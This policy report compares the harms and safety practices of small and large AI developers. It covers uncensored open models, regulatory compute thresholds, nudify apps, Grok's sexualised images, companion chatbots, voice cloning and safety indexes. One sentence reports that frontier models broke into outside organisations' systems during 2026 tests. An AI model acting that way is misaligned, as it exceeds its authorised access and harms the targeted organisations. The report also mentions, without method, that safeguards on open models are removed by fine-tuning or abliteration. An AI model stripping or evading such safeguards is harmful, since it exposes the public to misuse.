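People's use of these models is harder to track because the models run on users' own computers. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such a model. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or generating malware, and the rest as ambiguous. But published code is not evidence of a successful attack. WYSU's examples of misuse are anecdotal, such as a claim in an extremist chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" model to research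 explosives.

### The case that most modifications are harmless

Sokhansanj counted 8,608 models with signs of weakened safeguards on Hugging Face, about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models hosted there at the time. The count came from a keyword search, which misses models whose publishers don't advertise what they have done. But even if the true number were ten times as high, about 96% of the models on the site would be other kinds, such as models fine-tuned to answer questions about a company's products.

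Some models without refusals also have legitimate uses. WYSU's interviewees mention cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and describes highly motivated malicious actors as the greater concern.

A modifier can make a model safer, too. O'Brien and colleagues added a second safeguard to their filtered models, and it gave some protection when an attacker supplied the missing information in the prompt. Open weights let outsiders make improvements like this without asking the original developer. None of the counts shows how many modifications improve safety.

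*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open models would miss the deeper problem, because customers can also fine-tune many closed models. That is a good reason not to assume closed models are safe. But the developer of a closed model can inspect a customer's training examples and cut off their access, while the publisher of an open model can't do either.

The added danger also depends on what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss added little risk. By the same reasoning, one more uncensored copy of an old Llama model gives a criminal almost nothing new, but the first uncensored copy of a much better model might give them new capabilities. Wallace and colleagues warn against judging each release only by the risk it adds, since a series of small steps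 could still lead to a very dangerous model.

### What model cards can show about small publishers

A publisher on Hugging Face can describe a model and its risks on a page called a model card. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 cards from July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section related to risk, and 54,448 of those sections, about 85%, contained no substantive information. In nearly all of these, the publisher had left the default text that asks for a description of the risks. That leaves 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, with substantive information about risk.

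Hugging Face has many small publishers, so, given these figures, most of them probably document risks poorly or not at all. The figures do not show that small publishers do worse than large ones, because the 85% covers publishers of every size. They also count cards rather than publishers, so people who upload many models weigh more heavily. One student in 10a Labs' data had uploaded more than 26,000 models, enough to outweigh thousands of people who had each uploaded one.

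The risk section of a model card may be empty for harmless reasons. Someone who uploads a compressed copy may expect readers to consult the original model's card, and a model that identifies birds has few risks to describe. But a small company choosing a base model usually can't tell from its card whether someone who modified it earlier weakened its safeguards.

### Who answers for a modified model?

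In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties under the EU AI Act. As a rule of thumb, it does if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For V4-Pro, a third would be about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek used to train all of V3, and would cost more than $5 million at V3's price.

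The guideline means businesses that make minor changes don't have to document a model they didn't build. But it also exempts changes that remove safeguards using little computing power. The longest fine-tuning run in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments used about 0.06% as much training text as the original model, so it would have to be about 600 times as long to reach the one-third threshold. Abliteration involves no training, so it would never reach the threshold.

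Under the AI Act, a startup that sells hiring software built on an open model is the provider of that software, however little it fine-tuned the model. The Act's one-third test does not apply to finished high-risk systems like this one.

Whether California's SB 53 covers a company that fine-tunes someone else's model depends on whose compute counts towards the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. *More on SB 53*, written before the bill passed, argues that such a company has no duties, because the bill covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves. A reader disagreed in a comment, quoting a passage that includes both "the original training run" and later changes to "a preceding foundation model" in the total.

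The article's interpretation seems more natural. The passage the reader quoted explains how to measure a model's compute, while the definition of a developer asks how much that particular person used. A court could still decide otherwise. Suppose a company publishes a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and three others modify it:

| Modification | EU guideline | SB 53, counting only the modifier's compute | SB 53, counting the original run too |
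|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the weights to stop refusals, with no training | Not a model provider | No duties | Frontier developer, if the edit is a "material modification" |
| Fine-tuning with 10^23 FLOP (0.05% of the original) | Not a model provider | No duties | Frontier developer |
| Further training with 8 × 10^25 FLOP (40%) | Model provider | No duties | Frontier developer |

On the reader's interpretation, a hobbyist could become a frontier developer in an afternoon and would owe California a transparency report and incident reports. The dispute doesn't yet affect models such as V4-Pro, which took only about a tenth of the compute that California's threshold requires. *More on SB 53* also raises the opposite worry, that the original developer might have to update its own report when someone else substantially modifies its model. The author proposed a sentence to rule that out.

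Any duty on modifiers would also be hard to enforce, because publishers of open models often don't give their real names and responsibility can be spread over several businesses. 10a Labs describes how Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an independent developer to remove the refusals from a model that Mistral had paid to train. Venice sells the uncensored version.

Appenzeller and Perault use this kind of division to argue against thresholds based on training cost. They ask how much a developer's model cost if that developer spent $10 million fine-tuning a base model that another developer spent $40 million on. They would set the threshold by revenue instead, which is easier to assign to a single company. A low enough revenue threshold could cover the seller in the Venice case, but it would not cover someone who removes a model's safeguards and gives the model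 away.

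## What harm have small companies' AI products done, compared with large companies'?

Small companies' AI products have contributed to a wrongful arrest, fake nude images of schoolgirls and election fraud. Large companies' products have failed in similar ways, usually while reaching more people. No published study appears to compare harm rates by company size, so we can't tell from these cases how often small companies' products cause such harm.

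### Face recognition

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces. A police officer uploads a photo of a stranger, and the software finds matching pictures that Clearview copied from websites and social media. Kashmir Hill, who exposed the company in The New York Times in January 2020, called it tiny. Clearview already had about three billion images and said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its product. By 2024 the database contained over 30 billion images, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024).

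Most people in Clearview's database never agreed to be there, and a wrong match can do much more harm than a loss of privacy. In 2022, police in Georgia jailed a man for nearly a week over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The New York Times traced the arrest to a Clearview match.

Regulators have struggled to make Clearview pay. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in a decision dated 16 May 2024, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Clearview lost its right to appeal because it had not objected in time, but its chief legal officer called the fine "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). In the United States, Clearview didn't have enough cash to settle a class action, so the people suing it accepted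 a 23% stake in the company. The stake was worth about $52 million when a judge approved the deal in March 2025. This resembles the situation in Shavell's model, in which a firm can't pay for all the harm it does.

Facebook used face recognition on even more people. It had face templates for more than a billion users when it announced in 2021 that it would delete them. It paid $650 million to settle claims by users in Illinois, and its parent company, Meta, agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion. But Facebook mainly used the technology to suggest whom to tag in a photo, while Clearview let police identify strangers. Hill noted that Google's chairman had said in 2011 that his company was holding back a tool like the one Clearview later sold, because people could use it "in a very bad way".

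### "Nudify" apps

A nudify app turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. More than 100 websites offered this service and together drew millions of visitors a month, according to CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says*. One of the most popular, ClothOff, hid its owners and used other websites to disguise its payments. How many people it employs is therefore unknown, and a regulator could not tell whether it is above or below a size threshold.

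ClothOff's main site received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average earlier that year. Ten leading nudifier sites together received over 10 million, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The industry's revenue is small, however. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos reviewed 85 sites and estimated that they made up to $36 million a year. For phone apps, AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* cites an estimate of 483 million downloads from Apple's store and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue. The number of victims could be much higher or lower than the number of downloads, since one user can make hundreds of images or none.

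The victims are mostly women and girls, and many are schoolchildren whose classmates made the images. Lakatos cites a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young respondents said somebody had made a fake nude of them before they turned 18. The survey doesn't separate images made with small companies' apps from those made with other tools.

Most of these sites have almost no safeguards. In an audit of the ten most popular, researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman. Eight sites removed clothing from it, and six undressed her completely without asking for payment. The only safeguard the researchers found was a checkbox where users confirmed they had consent. Nine of the ten were still available in at least two EU countries after the EU's ban took effect in December 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026).

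Penalties have been light compared with the harm. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, fined Itai Tech, which runs the site Undress.cc, £50,000 for age checks too weak to stop children from seeing pornography, plus £5,000 for not answering a request for information. Neither fine was for letting users digitally undress people without their consent. Ofcom took into account that the company blocked British visitors soon after the investigation began.

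These small operators also depend on large companies for much of their reach. Indicator found that Meta had run more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools in 2025. Lakatos found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery services to 62 of the 85 sites, and that 53 let users log in with a Google account. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudify apps in their stores (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Large companies like Apple are easier to find than the owners of ClothOff, so acting through them may be the more practical way to stop the harm, even though small companies cause it.

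### Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. Grok's developer, xAI, also owned X and announced in January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion. xAI was large by valuation and reach, although Bommasani and colleagues had suggested a year earlier that it might count as small by headcount.

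Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million showed women in a sexualised way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images over a slightly longer period and classified about 65% as sexualised, which implies just over three million sexualised images in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, about one in 200, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000.

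The two estimates differ partly because the second includes men and children. The group also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so many of the three million were milder than a typical nudify site's output. They still did harm, because Grok posted them where victims' friends, colleagues and strangers could see.

Grok shows how reach can turn a moderate failure into a very large one. It posted 311,762 images in the nine days before its owner, Elon Musk, drew attention to the feature with a picture of himself in a bikini, and 14 times as many in the next nine days. If the share of sexualised images had stayed the same, the harm would have grown 14-fold without any change in the model or its safeguards.

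Conger and colleagues compare Grok's 1.8 million images with Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. But that compares images produced with videos stored. The nudify sites' traffic suggests that small companies may do as much harm over a longer period. The ten leading sites averaged about 2.9 million visits every nine days in October 2025. They have been running for years, and if a third of those visits produced one image each, the sites would have passed Grok's total in less than three weeks.

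xAI had devoted few people to preventing such problems. Its AI safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, contrasts that team with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU mentioned Grok as a risk.

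X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January and a week later said it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. At first these restrictions didn't apply to Grok's own app and website. Reuters later found that Grok was still making sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

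Several authorities acted quickly, but most had not reached a final decision by late 2026. California's attorney general demanded on 16 January that xAI stop (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). On 26 March a court in Amsterdam prohibited Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Ofcom's investigation of X was still open in October, without a finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so X could have to pay far more than Itai Tech did.

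### Companion chatbots

Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, lets people talk with chatbots that play characters. It had about 130 employees and roughly 20 million monthly users in August 2024, when Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license its technology and hire its founders.

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued, alleging that the company had made the product addictive to children and failed to protect them. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations that November. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with his family and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

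Smaller companion apps have faced similar accusations. In 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after talking for weeks with a chatbot on Chai, an app from a Californian startup. Chai had made the chatbot by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Replika, an app from the company Luka, had about two million users in 2023, according to Reuters. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly because Replika had no effective way to check users' ages.

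Large developers' general-purpose chatbots can harm people in the same way. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. The company estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. At the same rate, a chatbot with 20 million weekly users would have 30,000 such users a week.

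Most of those people were presumably in distress already, so the figures don't measure harm that ChatGPT caused, but they do show how many vulnerable people rely on its safeguards. If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 such users, it would affect 1,200 people a week at the larger company and 30 at the smaller one. A companion app would have to fail 40 times as often to affect as many people. It might well fail more often, because it encourages users to become emotionally attached, but nobody has published comparable figures for small apps.

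### Voice cloning

A voice-cloning system can imitate a person from a recording, sometimes one only a few seconds long. Criminals have used cloned voices to pose as victims' relatives who urgently need money. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. Bloomberg reported that the voice was made with a product from ElevenLabs, then a startup with about 40 employees and a valuation of just over $1 billion. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million but did not fine ElevenLabs.

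In 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* compared the safeguards of six providers. It found that four had not taken basic steps to prevent people from cloning a voice without permission. NBC Miami describes what each company required:

| Company | Check before cloning a voice | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Ticking a box to confirm permission | Anyone can tick it |
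| Resemble AI | Recording the voice live | Consumer Reports played an existing recording from a computer |
| Descript | Recording a specific consent statement | A clone from another service could read the statement |

Investors had valued ElevenLabs at $3.3 billion by then, yet it relied on the same tick-box as Lovo, a much smaller company. Descript had the best check but was not the largest of the six. This is some evidence that size does not explain differences among specialist firms, but six companies are far too few to establish a pattern. The comparison also covers only the check before cloning, and a provider can add other safeguards, such as blocking the voices of famous politicians or tracing a recording to the account that made it.

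All six were far smaller than Google or Meta. OpenAI, which was also much larger than the six, had demonstrated a system in March 2024 that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio, but did not release it widely, citing the potential for misuse. As with face recognition, small companies were selling something that a larger one had decided was too risky to offer to everybody. A company that earns most of its money elsewhere loses little by holding a product back, while a voice-cloning startup may have nothing else to sell.

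### Models for chemistry and biology

Some small organisations build models that have far fewer users than a chatbot or image generator but could contribute to much worse harm. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery firm in North Carolina, used AI to suggest possible medicines. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, its scientists investigated how somebody could misuse the software. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reported that in less than six hours the software generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons.

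Nobody made any of the molecules, and no one was harmed. The toxicity scores were predictions, some of which were probably wrong, and an attacker would still have to make the substance and handle it without being killed. But Urbina and colleagues described their employer as one very small company among hundreds doing similar work. A regulator could not have told from its headcount or revenue what the software could do.

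Models for biology raise similar concerns, and many come from universities. In 2025, Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological models and found that only about 3% had any safeguards. *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in its highest category of concern, including eight that were fully open.

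Many biological models have little potential for misuse, so the 3% figure is less alarming than it sounds. A model that predicts how a common enzyme folds needs less protection than one that designs viruses, so the 13 tools in the highest category matter more than the other 44. Neither survey compares safeguards at small and large organisations or documents an attack that used one of the models.

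Individual cases don't clearly split by company size either. EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, removed the sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins from the training data for the version of its protein model ESM3 that it published in 2024. Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, only through a website, and later gave the parameters to academics who applied for them. Both companies took precautions that most academic groups did not.

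A size exemption for companies may not apply to these groups. A university laboratory with ten researchers might belong to an institution with 20,000 employees and have no revenue from its models. The state laws on frontier models would rarely cover these groups, because almost all biological models use far less computing power than the laws' threshold.

### Large platforms and other people's AI

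A large company can also spread harm from AI tools that it did not make. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had received billions of views in the EU. Some used AI-generated or altered videos and images that falsely showed public figures profiting from an investment. Meta can still contest the preliminary finding. If the Commission confirms the breach, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

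This harm is hard to assign by company size because a single scam can depend on both a small company and a large one. A scammer might clone a celebrity's voice with a startup's product, then pay Meta to show the advertisement to a million people. The startup's product makes the advertisement more convincing, and Meta provides nearly all of its audience.

Large companies' own systems can do harm at this scale too. In November 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that the AI system that chooses which videos TikTok users see next can draw people into harmful "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The most capable general-purpose models have caused other kinds of problems. For example, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

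### What incident databases can show

Researchers would ideally compare the number of people harmed per million uses of small and large companies' products, but they can't do this with incident databases. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, lists each system's alleged developer but not the developer's revenue or number of employees. Researchers could look up those figures, but they would be missing for companies like ClothOff that hide their owners.

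The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor groups news reports about the same event and uses AI to classify them. Its entry for the Itai Tech fine, OECD's *AI Nudification Site Fined for Failing Age Verification Safeguards* (2025), says the site's failure "potentially" exposed children to harmful content, yet classifies the event as realised harm. The entry shows that a regulator acted, but not how many children saw the site or how many people its users digitally undressed.

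If journalists favour stories about famous companies, the counts could be badly misleading. Suppose large companies' products cause 100 harmful failures in a year and small companies' products cause 1,000. If journalists write about half of the failures at large companies and 1% of those at small ones, a database will contain 50 incidents from large companies and 10 from small ones. Small companies would have caused 91% of the failures but only 17% of the recorded incidents.

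Regulators may share journalists' focus on famous companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protected children who used their companion chatbots. It did not include Chai or Luka. Starting with the largest providers makes sense for an agency with limited staff, because it covers the most children, but it also means official records contain more about those providers than about small ones.

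Even a complete list of incidents would be hard to interpret. A database might count Grok's 1.8 million images as one entry and the man wrongly jailed in Georgia as another, so the number of entries would be a poor measure of total harm. Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of products, users or uses. Small companies that caused 30% of incidents would be safer than average if they provided 60% of all uses, but much more dangerous than average if they provided 5%. Large companies occasionally publish their number of users, but small ones often don't, and no public source gives total use by size of developer.

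### How many AI firms are small?

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Companies performing or funding artificial intelligence technology R&D, by company size* estimates that 50,367 U.S. companies carried out or paid for AI research and development in 2021. Slightly more than half of them, 25,616, had one to four employees.

| Employees | Firms with AI research | Share of all firms that size |
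|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 25,616 | 0.9% |
| 5–9 | 9,297 | 1.0% |
| 10–49 | 10,250 | 1.0% |
| 50–249 | 3,419 | 1.9% |
| 250–4,999 | 1,428 | 4.5% |
| 5,000–24,999 | 276 | 18.4% |
| 25,000 or more | 100 | 26.8% |

A company with at least 25,000 employees was almost 30 times as likely to do AI research as one with fewer than five. But there were so many small companies that about 96% of the companies doing AI research had fewer than 250 employees, the EU's limit for an SME. The invented country at the beginning of this report had the same pattern.

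In the survey, there were about 27 firms with fewer than 250 employees for each larger one. An exemption for the smaller firms would therefore miss less than half of the harm only if each larger firm caused, on average, more than about 27 times as much harm as a smaller one. If 1% of the smaller firms and 10% of the larger ones had a hazardous product, the smaller firms would have 73% of the hazardous products.

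Differences in reach can be much larger than a 27-fold difference in failure rates. A product with 10 million users has 1,000 times the reach of one with 10,000. Large firms could therefore easily cause most of the harm that depends on the number of users, such as harm from chatbots' bad advice. The calculation is less reassuring about small firms when one user is enough to cause the harm, as in an attack with a toxic chemical.

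The survey has serious limits here. It covers research, not products, so it counts a firm that paid for one experiment but leaves out one that only resold another company's model. It is also from the year before ChatGPT appeared. Many more small companies can now build AI products by buying access to a model or downloading one, so the true number is probably much higher.

### How many startups build high-risk systems?

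A count of firms would be more useful if it showed what their products did. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of 628 German AI startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, comes closest to doing this. The researchers collected descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI from the startups' websites and other public material. They used a language model to sort the uses into the EU AI Act's risk classes, had lawyers review the results, and gave each startup the class of its riskiest use.

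Of the 628 startups, 69 could not be classified. Among the other 559, 142 (25.4%) had a high-risk system, 147 had only transparency duties, such as telling people that they were talking to a chatbot, and 270 had neither kind of duty. The high-risk share of all 628 would be between 23% and 34%, depending on how many of the unclassified startups had high-risk systems. High-risk systems were most common in health care, transport and products for several industries, such as hiring software.

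The institute's 25.4% is compatible with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, although the institute concludes that the estimate does not apply to German startups. The Commission estimated a share of applications, whereas the institute's figure is a share of startups, which had about four applications each. If every application had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of startups with four applications would have at least one that was high-risk.

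The study also doesn't compare startups with large companies, so it can't show whether startups are more or less likely to build high-risk systems. The legal class doesn't measure harm either. A well-tested medical device is high-risk under the Act, while a companion chatbot may only have to tell users that it is an AI. Still, if about a quarter of these startups make products the EU considers risky enough to regulate closely, regulators can't assume that a small AI company's product is harmless.

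The researchers found no startup with a prohibited system. That is mildly reassuring about companies that openly describe their work to customers and investors, but such a survey would be unlikely to include a business like ClothOff.

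## Do startups take fewer safety precautions than large AI developers?

Nobody has compared the safety precautions of a representative sample of startups with those of large AI developers. Researchers have rated a few dozen prominent companies, mostly on what they publish. In the best-known rating, the smaller developers now score lower than most of the larger ones. But Anthropic ranked first in that rating when it was much smaller than its rivals, and two startups score near the top of another.

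### Grades for nine leading developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers about twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents, news reports and test results, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, which the institute converted to numbers from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+) and averaged.

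| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
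| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are the small developers in this group. Four of the six larger companies scored higher than all three. The other two, Alibaba and xAI, scored higher than DeepSeek and Mistral but lower than Z.ai. This is the clearest evidence that smaller developers near the frontier take fewer precautions.

However, the five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. Answering let them describe precautions they had not published, and companies earned credit on one of the 37 indicators just for taking part. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor precautions from one that says little about them. It also can't verify most of what companies report, and it leaves out some important precautions, such as spending to protect model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose them.

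### Anthropic when it was small

The institute's first index, in 2024, graded six companies. A forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, quotes IEEE Spectrum's account of the results. Anthropic came first with a C. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) received D+ or lower, and Meta failed. Anthropic had perhaps 1,000 employees at the time, and Meta had about 74,000.

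Anthropic was even smaller in September 2023, when it published the first frontier safety framework. It had perhaps 200 employees then, and California's current law would not have required the framework because Anthropic's revenue was far below the $500 million threshold.

Anthropic is a poor guide to other small companies, because its founders left OpenAI partly out of concern about safety. A startup of the same size whose founders lack that concern might behave very differently. xAI's safety team, for example, stayed tiny while the company raised billions of dollars.

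Anthropic has also stayed at the top of the index while growing into one of the world's largest AI companies. If rank depended mainly on size, Anthropic's should have changed a lot. Meta rose from a failing grade in 2024 to sixth place in late 2025 and fourth in July 2026 without a comparable change in size.

### Who kept the Seoul promise?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the research nonprofit METR, lists 12 that had done so by December 2025.

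Eight of the 20 signatories are long-established corporations, and six of them (75%) had published a framework: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia. IBM and Samsung had not. The other 12 signatories are younger and mostly smaller, and six of them (50%) had published one: Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Magic, OpenAI and xAI. With so few organisations, a gap at least this large in the corporations' favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if size had no effect.

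Magic, which builds AI for programmers, said in August 2024 that it had 23 people, while IBM and Samsung each had more than 200,000. Magic's safety policy shows that a company doesn't need many employees to write one, although carrying one out can require expensive tests.

A published framework is not necessarily a good one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, and the framework from Cohere, a Canadian startup, scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The 26-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is small compared with the 66 points by which even Anthropic's framework fell short of a full score.

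Companies may also fail to keep their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies kept them unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

### Two startups near the top for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their foundation models, which are models trained on broad data. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

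Most of the indicators concern matters such as training data and energy use, which have little to do with safety. Ten are more relevant here, covering whether a company discloses which risks it considered, how it tested for them before release, who outside the company tested the model, which safeguards it added, and how well those safeguards work. The table shows these ten separately, using the index's scores for risks and for safeguards in the model.

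| Company | Size | All indicators (of 100) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Large | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Small | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Small | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Large | 46 | 7 |
| Google | Large | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Large | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Large | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Small | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Large | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Large | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Small | 18 | 1 |
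| Midjourney | Small | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Large | 14 | 0 |

The table counts xAI as large because of the money it had raised. Pairing each small company with each large one gives 40 pairs. Across all 100 indicators, the large company scored higher in 21 pairs and the small one in 18, with one tie. Size therefore barely predicts which of two companies is more transparent. It is a slightly better predictor on the ten indicators about risks and safeguards, where the large company scored higher in 23 pairs and the small one in 14.

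AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, disclosed twice as much about risks and safeguards as Google. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the only four companies that tested their models' risks before release and published the results on release. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero on risk disclosure, but so did the larger developers Alibaba and xAI.

A company's transparency seems to depend more on its customers than on its size. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses are considerably more transparent. The four that do, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, score 68 on average, compared with 29 for the other nine. A bank buying a model may ask how its developer trained and tested it, but someone using an app to make pictures probably won't.

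Writer and AI21 Labs may also have had less reason to keep details secret. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Leading developers spend far more. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. A company behind the leading developers reveals fewer valuable secrets when it publishes details, and probably has fewer dangerous capabilities to test for.

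These scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports for the index averaged 54, while the six whose information the researchers had to gather themselves averaged 25. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy. That problem may mainly affect startups, but Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia also declined, and they had plenty of staff for the task.

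Transparency scores have changed too quickly for company size to explain them. AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stricter indicators caused some of the decline, but Writer and IBM improved under the same indicators. Stanford HAI concludes that scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

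### Startups that build AI agents

Most startups use somebody else's model instead of training their own, so ratings of model developers leave them out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers some of these companies. It examined 30 AI agents that were available to the public at the end of 2025, looking for eight kinds of safety information about each one, including its guardrails, the results of internal safety tests and any testing by outsiders.

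A review of 30 AI agents across eight categories of safety information found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the review found no information on outside testing for 23. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported most consistently. Claude Code, an Anthropic product, was the only agent with information in all eight categories. Agents from two much smaller companies, Manus and Moonshot AI, had the least, with information in one category each.

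The contrast between these companies suggests startups disclose less, but large companies selling business software often disclosed little as well. Agents for automating office work lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. The developers of these office agents range from startups such as n8n to corporations such as SAP and Salesforce. They tended to treat safety as a matter of data security and certification, and often left customers to set up the guardrails.

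One basic precaution is a way to stop an agent while it is working. Staufer and colleagues could not find this feature documented for four agents. The startup n8n made one of them, but the other three came from Alibaba, HubSpot and IBM, which are larger companies. These agents may have undocumented stop buttons, since the researchers relied on public information and didn't test the products.

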